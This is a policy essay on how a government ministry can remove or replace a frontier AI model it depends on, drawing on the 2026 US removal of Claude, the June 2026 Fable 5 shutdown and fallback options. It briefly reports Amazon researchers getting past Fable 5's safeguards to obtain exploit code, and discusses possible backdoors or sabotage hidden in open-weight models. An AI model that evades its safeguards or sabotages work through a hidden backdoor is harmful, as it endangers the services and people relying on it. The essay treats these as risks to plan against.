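The pensions ministry's letters are one of the eight. The ministry receives 10,000 a week, and its 100 clerks each handle 100 with the model's help. Without the model, each handles 50, so 5,000 letters a week go unanswered. A three-week gap leaves a backlog of 15,000. If the clerks work overtime to clear an extra 1,000 a week, they need 15 weeks to catch up. A 12-week gap would leave 60,000 letters, which would take more than a year to clear.

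The ministry can do better by sorting the post. If 4,000 of the weekly letters concern money, the clerks can answer all of those on time and let the acknowledgements wait. Bringing back 50 former letter-writers would also halve the backlog, but somebody has to know who they are, and they would need current templates and access to the case system.

Clerks also need practice working without the model. If each clerk did this for one day in every 20, at half the usual speed, the ministry would lose 2.5% of its output. That loss seems reasonable in return for knowing that the pensions service can run for a month without its model. The ministry would also get a current measure of how accurate clerks are on their own, which it needs when deciding whether a model is good enough.

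### The US government's removal of Claude

In 2026 the United States ordered its own agencies to stop using an American developer's models. The United States is a developer state, but this is the closest published case to removing a frontier model from services that rely on it.

The dispute was about contract terms. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

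| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump gives the order; the government's personnel office blocks Claude immediately |
| 5 March | A Pentagon memorandum gives its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief expects to need more than a month just to start the move for operations in Iran |
| Late March | A federal court in California suspends the contractor ban and one of two supply chain designations |
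| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing replacements |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 10 September | An official puts the move of classified work at about 90% complete |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

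#### Chat tools went in days, military systems in months

Civilian agencies mostly used Claude for office work. FedScoop lists analytical reports at the Department of Commerce, a trial of coding help at Idaho National Laboratory and document summaries at Customs and Border Protection. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reports that Treasury, State and Health confirmed they were complying with the directive. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available on Treasury's systems.

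These agencies could move quickly because staff who lose one chatbot can open another. The health department sent its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, and the State Department replaced the model behind its internal chatbot, StateChat, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. StateChat's design was sensible because the department owned the interface and could change the model behind it. Not every agency had a substitute. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

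Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems took far longer. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the order. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated that it would take more than a month to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, more than three months after the order, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

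The 90% figure comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He told reporters on 10 September that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. By 10 September, 195 days had passed since Trump's order, so the Pentagon had missed both the six-month limit and its own 180-day deadline. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the removal was still going on when the appeals court ruled on 25 September.

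Michael also reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. That may be true, but Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the removal, so he had reason to call it a success. Nobody appears to have published error rates from before and after the move. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace a model in about seven months, but without those error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the work got better or worse.

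#### Exceptions

Despite the order, the government began to accept Anthropic's best model, Mythos, within two months of calling the company a danger to national security. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos around the time it presented the model in April, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use it. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use it too.

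A smaller state should expect the same temptation. If it bans a developer who later releases something far better than the alternatives, ministries will ask for exceptions. It is better to decide beforehand who can grant an exception and when it expires, because otherwise each ministry will set its own rules.

#### What the courts allowed

The two courts applied different laws and reached opposite results. The California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But it stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and that agencies could still lawfully end their contracts. A ministry that only wants to change suppliers would face much less legal risk than one that announces a punishment on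 social media.

The court also criticised the lack of any record of less drastic measures. The Washington court, applying a broader law, was more forgiving on this point. It accepted that Hegseth had chosen a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. It also allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it, because the matter was urgent. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

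None of this binds courts outside the United States. But a ministry with a good inventory can show a judge, with little extra work, which uses of the model it examined and why a narrower measure would have failed.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it. By then the Pentagon will probably have finished moving off Claude. A victory for Anthropic could remove the label, but it wouldn't put Claude back into Maven. It is unclear how many civilian agencies went back to Claude after the California court suspended the measures against it in March.

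#### Why it would be harder for a non-developer state

The United States had several other frontier developers at home that all wanted the work. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. The pensions ministry can also choose among foreign suppliers, but most of them are subject to the same one or two governments.

The Pentagon could also keep using the old model during the move. Anthropic had no means to access, alter or shut down the versions it had delivered for classified work. The government threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered several times to assist with a change of supplier. A ministry with an ordinary hosted account has no copy of the model and can't make such a threat. If the developer closes the account, the ministry loses the service that day.

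The reason for the removal matters even more. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and distrusted its future updates, but it was willing to run the existing model for another six months, even during a war. If it had discovered that Claude was corrupting target lists, it could not have waited. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the American case about planned removals, but very little about emergency ones. The case also suggests that six months may not be enough for a ministry with less money and fewer engineers to remove a model from its most deeply embedded systems.

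### Cancelled public-sector systems

Governments have often switched off older automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied 61 that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Some agencies had concluded that their system didn't work well enough, while others responded to lawsuits, press investigations or protests. The Dutch government, for example, stopped using SyRI, which searched combined personal data for signs of benefit fraud, after a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind it violated the right to private life.

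The study shows that cancellation is normal, and that outsiders often had to force it. An agency that has paid for a system and defended it in public finds it hard to admit that the system has failed. If a ministry publishes its test results and error limits, outsiders have better evidence than anecdotes.

The study has serious limits as a guide to removing a frontier model, though. Most of these systems did one job, such as scoring families for risk or flagging benefit claims. An agency could usually stop using one and let its staff decide, as they had before. A general-purpose model may be doing 40 jobs in ten departments, so a decision about one programme wouldn't remove it. The study also covers only cancellations that became public, so it can't show how often agencies wanted to stop a system but couldn't.

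A government still has to correct a system's past errors after removing it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients, and in May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. If the pensions ministry removes its model because it misquoted the rule on widows' pensions in letters, the ministry still has to find the people who received them. It therefore needs to keep its logs, and its right to investigate past errors, after the contract ends.

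### Britain's removal of Huawei equipment

Britain's decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G phone networks is the best-known case of a state pulling out foreign technology it already depended on. In January 2020 the government planned to limit Huawei's share. In May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, and British security officials concluded they could no longer vouch for the company's future equipment. On 14 July ministers banned new purchases from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

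UK ministers estimated that the restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by a total of two to three years. The law that let them enforce the restrictions passed in November 2021. Legally binding orders followed in October 2022 and gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the core of their networks, 11 months longer than first planned.

Removing an AI model would probably be cheaper and faster than removing phone network equipment. Engineers had to visit thousands of masts, whereas the ministry can reach all of its software from one office. Phone equipment also lasts many years, and a long deadline let operators replace much of it when it was due for replacement anyway. Frontier models have shorter working lives, so the ministry could do the same with a shorter deadline.

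In another respect the comparison with Huawei is too optimistic. Huawei antennas that were already installed kept carrying calls after the ban, so operators could spread the work of replacing them over seven years. But a developer or its home government can switch off a hosted model with little or no warning. Britain also had two large European suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson, ready to replace Huawei. A European ministry that gives up its American model can turn to Mistral, but may have to accept a weaker model.

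## Fallback models and guarantees of supply

Britain could order Huawei out of its networks because phone operators had other suppliers. If a ministry has no replacement for the model it uses, the developer has little reason to believe a threat to refuse it or to hurry with a fix. A fallback model that the ministry has already tested makes the threat believable, even if the ministry never switches to it.

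The ministry also needs less evidence to act. In the earlier example, a removal that cost £9 million was justified only if the probability of a serious fault was above 50%. If a ready fallback cuts the cost to £1.5 million, the threshold falls to about 14%.

The same fallback helps when somebody else ends the service, as happened to users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### The June 2026 shutdown

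Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the version with strong safeguards against hacking, went on general sale, while Mythos went only to security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and company staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Amazon researchers still found a way around them. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

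After the government learned of Amazon's report, officials told Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June to pull both models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. They cited a national security threat without describing it. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the directive itself. On either account, Anthropic had less than a working day to comply.

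The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used the models through a cloud company also lost access, because the order applied to the developer. Buying the same model through two cloud companies would therefore not have preserved access.

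Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that several weaker models could spot the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its claims are specific enough for others with access to those models to check.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Among other commitments, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for the government's own tests.

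Fable returned with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable now passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

#### What foreign users lost and said

Most public services probably lost very little. The models had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running, so a pensions ministry using a fixed snapshot of Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing. Faster adopters did worse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that stopped mid-task, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its Canadian teams' loss of access. ENISA, which had already waited a long time for Mythos, had to wait longer.

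The precedent alarmed foreign leaders more, because the same kind of letter could have named a model their ministries had used for two years. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission wanted such measures to "not be discriminatory". A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affected its allies.

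Protest achieved little. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that Washington had not seriously considered its allies, and that they lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute. If he is right, Washington had no grievance against its allies for them to settle, so they had nothing to offer.

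The order may not have been lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control law, which had covered transfers of technology but not the use of a model. No court ruled on the order before the controls ended, so the government can try to impose similar controls again.

### A second hosted supplier

The quickest fallback is an account with another developer. The ministry can switch within hours if engineers have already adapted its instructions to the second model and tested it. The ministry pays for the testing and upkeep, plus a little traffic to keep the connection working. It gets a frontier model, but usually can't inspect it any more deeply than the first.

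Having two American suppliers protects the ministry if one company fails, but not against action by the US government. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved. For five days, most foreign customers could use neither company's newest model, though the older models remained available.

A fallback supplier offers less protection if it is under the same government as the main one. Suppose two American suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given month, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing both is 0.25%. If there is also a 2% chance that the US government restricts both at once, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2%. A third American supplier would hardly reduce that, because the same restriction would cover it too.

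Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want the two suppliers to be in different producer countries where possible, which in practice means the United States and China. Few ministers would agree to let a pensions ministry send widows' letters to computers in China. Mistral is an easier choice politically, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that it relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers.

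Capacity could also run short. When a large developer goes offline, its customers all turn to the same few competitors, and a new customer on an ordinary account may wait behind everyone else. The ministry should pay for reserved capacity, at least for its essential services.

### An open-weight model on national computers

A government that holds a model's weights and runs them on its own machines can keep using the model even if it loses its accounts abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The facility has to be large enough for the model, and for Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips working together. Building it takes months at least, so a government can't wait until it is notified that its foreign access will end.

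#### How far behind open models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the most careful estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Open models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

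The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

These figures may overstate open models' prospects. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April, and AISI doesn't claim to know when open models will match them. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in July but fell well short of the strongest closed models, at least one of which was already three months old. The result also covers only hacking. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

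A seven-month lag matters a great deal to a team defending a power grid against attackers who may have a better model, but much less to the pensions ministry. If the ministry froze its model in January and still uses it in December, an open model seven months behind the frontier is as good as the best model of May, and so ahead of the ministry's own. The ministry can use its private test set to check whether the open model also writes better pension letters.

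#### The objection that the best ones are Chinese

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that states can't rely on Chinese open models in the fields where capability matters most. It cites the models' alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's values and the possibility of backdoors. It also argues that the supply may not last, because frontier models cost billions to train and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest two Qwen models.

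A government that holds the weights of its fallback model can inspect them, and nobody can withdraw its copy. But even a clean inspection can't rule out a backdoor, and holding one version doesn't guarantee access to the next. If China stopped releasing weights, the fallback would keep working, but its knowledge and its resistance to new attacks would go out of date.

Running the model at home, on computers with no outside connection, removes the most obvious danger, which is that it could send letters to Beijing. Its training could still lead it to sabotage some of the drafts. That would be a serious worry in a system that controls a power station, but less so in an office where a clerk reads every draft. Leicht told Axios that open Chinese models would make an attractive back-up for some applications, at relatively little risk. Drafting the pensions ministry's letters is probably one of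 them.

For more sensitive work, a government could also keep an American or European open model and accept its weaker performance. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are both less capable than their makers' closed models, but they don't raise the same suspicion of Beijing.

The US government could make Chinese weights harder to use. In July 2026, after reports that it might restrict them, a start-up association and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta protested. In its letter, the association sensibly distinguished between a service operated by a foreign adversary and public weights run domestically. Since the US government might not accept that distinction, Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store lawfully obtained weights now and not to count on downloading them later.

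### A jointly built model

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, proposes that states share the cost of training a model and then each run it at home. It compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies, so the states would need to pay for the writing only once. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents, and counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of those researchers now work for American laboratories and would have to want to leave.

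Leicht estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years, but stresses that only the order of magnitude is reliable. More than half would pay for three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost about $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go on keeping voters and host regions content. If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch.

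Existing public computers are far below that scale. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 chips, less than 1% of Leicht's figure. Five European "gigafactories" of 100,000 chips each would supply about a sixth of it, and the Commission opened the tender for them only on 30 July.

The project is meant to reduce American control, but the partners would also have to buy nearly all the chips from Nvidia, an American company. Leicht suggests that they deter Washington from blocking the sale by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that chipmakers need. He calls this highly risky, and expects the United States to tempt individual partners away with better offers. He doesn't think the project will happen.

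An auditor would be better placed here than under any other option, because the member states could use the founding agreement to give auditors access to the training data, logs and staff. But the states would then be auditing a company they own and have spent hundreds of billions on, so the auditors would need protection from their own ministers.

### A national model as a reserve

*Against Comparative Advantage* more modestly proposes a state-backed laboratory whose model serves as an "always-on fallback" when access to American AI is severely limited. The country would still buy American models for normal use. A decent fallback would also help it bargain, because a developer can't charge as much to a customer who has an alternative.

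The essay takes its title from South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to concentrate on machinery instead of steel, since it had little iron ore and was far from suppliers. By 1981 the Bank called POSCO, a Korean company, the world's most efficient steel producer. The story is a fair reason not to dismiss a country's prospects, but it is one success picked with hindsight. Unlike frontier AI developers, the leading steel producers also weren't improving their product every two months.

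The cost of a national model depends on whether the country adapts an existing model or trains its own. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, and the result may work very well for pension letters. But the country inherits whatever was hidden in the original weights. Training from scratch lets it document all the data, but takes far more money and chips. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even a fallback model trained from scratch can depend on an American company for its hardware.

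Leicht objects that governments grow attached to national champions and force their own offices to use inferior products. He also thinks a developer some months behind the frontier won't protect anyone if the United States restricts access to frontier models, and that importing is better if it doesn't.

In June 2026, access ended and then returned after 19 days, which fits neither case. A weaker model would have kept the pensions ministry's letters going out in the meantime, which is all the ministry would have wanted from it. Leicht accepts this use in an earlier essay, where he suggests that Mistral could be a joint fallback for Europe. His warning about inferior products still deserves attention, and a ministry can address it by paying for the fallback from a separate budget and letting clerks use the better model on ordinary days.

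| Alternative | Cost | Delay | Capability | What the state can audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted supplier | Upkeep and testing of a second set-up | Hours if ready, otherwise months | Frontier | Little more than any customer |
| Open weights at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national facility | Months to build, then hours | Four to seven months behind on hacking | Weights and internal workings, seldom the training data |
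| Jointly built model | About $500 billion over four years | At least two years | Frontier, if it succeeds | Everything, if the founding agreement allows it |
| National model | Millions of dollars to adapt open weights, far more to train from scratch | Months, or years from scratch | Behind the frontier, perhaps good in the national language | Everything the national laboratory did itself |

The options in the first two rows are the realistic ones for a mid-sized state that wants to be able to refuse a model soon. They fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to have both.

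### Layering, importing or aligning

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend roughly this combination, which they call a layered strategy. A state would negotiate guarantees of access, run some models at home, keep open weights as a hedge, pool facilities with neighbours, train people and maintain basic computer security. They point out that the US, in a memorandum of June 2026, told its own security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep control of their systems. However, a small state that tries all six measures may do them all badly. A ministry that can afford only one should probably start with tested open weights for its essential services.

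In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht puts more weight on buying the best AI. He expects firms and governments with weaker AI to lose out to competitors and attackers, and he thinks access through ordinary accounts is too unstable for something so important. He argues that governments should instead sign framework agreements with developers that cover government use and set terms for local companies.

Leicht separates the risks of importing AI by severity. A developer may raise its prices, which a country can counter with software that can switch suppliers. The developer may also throttle supply when computing power is scarce, which is harder to prevent because nobody can stockpile AI output as they can oil. The most severe risk is that the developer's government cuts the country off. In April, Leicht called a cutoff a "nuclear option" and only a distant danger. One happened two months later, almost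 absent-mindedly by his account.

Chatham House regards alignment with one power as the most coherent choice for many states. A state commits itself to American or Chinese technology and gets better access, lower costs and security in return. The United Arab Emirates did this with the United States and secured a large data centre project. Chatham House acknowledges the risk that the chosen power may become unwilling or unable to supply. It advises states to put the terms in writing and keep enough experts of their own to be able to end the arrangement if the terms get worse.

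Aligning with the United States could still weaken a state's ability to refuse a model. An aligned state can drop one American model for another, but it may have to give up Chinese weights, which are its best protection against Washington. The Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department tells members of an American-led supply pact that they can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent it. A government about to sign such a pact should ask whether it may keep a Chinese model in a locked data centre.

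### What an access guarantee is worth

A developer can promise a ministry uninterrupted service, but it will obey its own government first. In June Anthropic complied with its government's order the same day, and customers generally had no contractual remedy. A better contract might have entitled them to compensation, which would have been useful but would not have restored the service. Microsoft has made a stronger promise than most, telling European customers that it would go to court against an order to suspend its services. However, a service can stay suspended while the court decides, and HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's choice to negotiate may have been quicker than a lawsuit.

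Only the developer's home government can promise not to interfere with supply. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies, as they do for energy and defence supplies. A government that signed such terms could still break them in an emergency, and the June order was presented as an emergency measure. GPS is a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

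A narrow guarantee is more likely to survive than a broad one. The ministry needs time to switch models, not permanent access to the newest one. In the earlier example with 40 applications, a team of ten could move all the essential ones to a ready replacement in 21 days. An ally could therefore ask that named public services keep their current version for 30 days after any order, with stricter filters if Washington insists. Letting a pensions office keep using a model to draft letters during that time would pose almost no risk to American security.

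The developer must know in advance which accounts those are. It shut everyone out in June partly because it couldn't tell its customers apart, so even if the letter had exempted allied governments, the exemption would have been hard to apply that evening. Registering the accounts, and testing that the developer can keep them open while it closes the others, makes it practical for engineers to carry out a diplomatic promise.

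Holding a copy of the closed model inside the country would be an even stronger guarantee. The Pentagon's copies of Claude kept running because Anthropic couldn't reach them. Few developers would give a foreign ministry such a copy, and the June order covered transfers within a country as well as exports, so the operator might break American law by using it. But the decision to stop would at least lie with an operator the ministry could contact directly.

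The value of any guarantee depends on what the government that gave it would lose by breaking it. A state that supplies chipmaking machines or hosts large data centres can threaten to withhold them. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that this works only if the state can bear the retaliation, which few can. A small state should treat a guarantee as a way to get a few weeks' notice of a cutoff, and plan for the possibility of getting none.

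### Testing the fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to test the switch to a domestic model regularly. An untested fallback tends to fail for dull reasons, such as an expired password or instructions that nobody has updated for a year. A programme for the pensions ministry could look like this:

| Test | How often | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Both models draft the same letters, and clerks send only the main model's | Monthly | Loss of quality |
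| One office works on the fallback for a day | Every three months | Whether templates, software and clerks cope |
| All essential services switch on the same day, with the main supplier's addresses blocked | Yearly | Capacity and forgotten dependencies |
| A manager orders a switch without warning | Yearly | How long it takes |

The ministry should set minimum service levels before the first test. It might require the fallback to handle all 4,000 weekly letters about money on time, with a wrong entitlement in no more than 2% of drafts. Acknowledgements could wait three weeks. It should also set a time limit for the switch, say four hours. If the fallback misses a minimum, the ministry needs more chips, better instructions or another model, and it shouldn't count on being able to refuse until the shortfall is fixed.

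A fallback model can be noticeably worse than the main one and still be worth using. Suppose the main model gets 1% of entitlements wrong, the fallback gets 2% wrong, and clerks catch half of the errors from either. Over 19 days, the ministry would send about 54 more wrong letters about money than usual. If it had no fallback and its clerks worked by hand, about 13,600 letters would go unanswered. Some of the people left waiting would be worse off than those sent a wrong figure, which the ministry can correct later.

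The tests would also send out some wrong letters. The ministry handles about 800 letters about money on a full day, so at those error rates, switching the whole office for a day would add about four wrong ones. A second clerk can check the drafts on test days and catch most of the errors. The ministry should record the error rate before that check, or the fallback will look more accurate than it is.

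The yearly test matters most when several ministries share a fallback. Each may pass when tested alone, but after a real cutoff they would all switch to the fallback within the hour and could overload it. The test should also block access to the foreign cloud company's services as well as the developer's. An open-weight model that runs on rented American computers, or needs an American login service to start, could fail at the same time as the model it is supposed to replace.

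When Fable 5 returned in July, clerks would have been glad to have it back and might have switched the same morning. But it returned with a new filter, so the ministry should test it on the private letters too, and keep clerks on the fallback until it passes.
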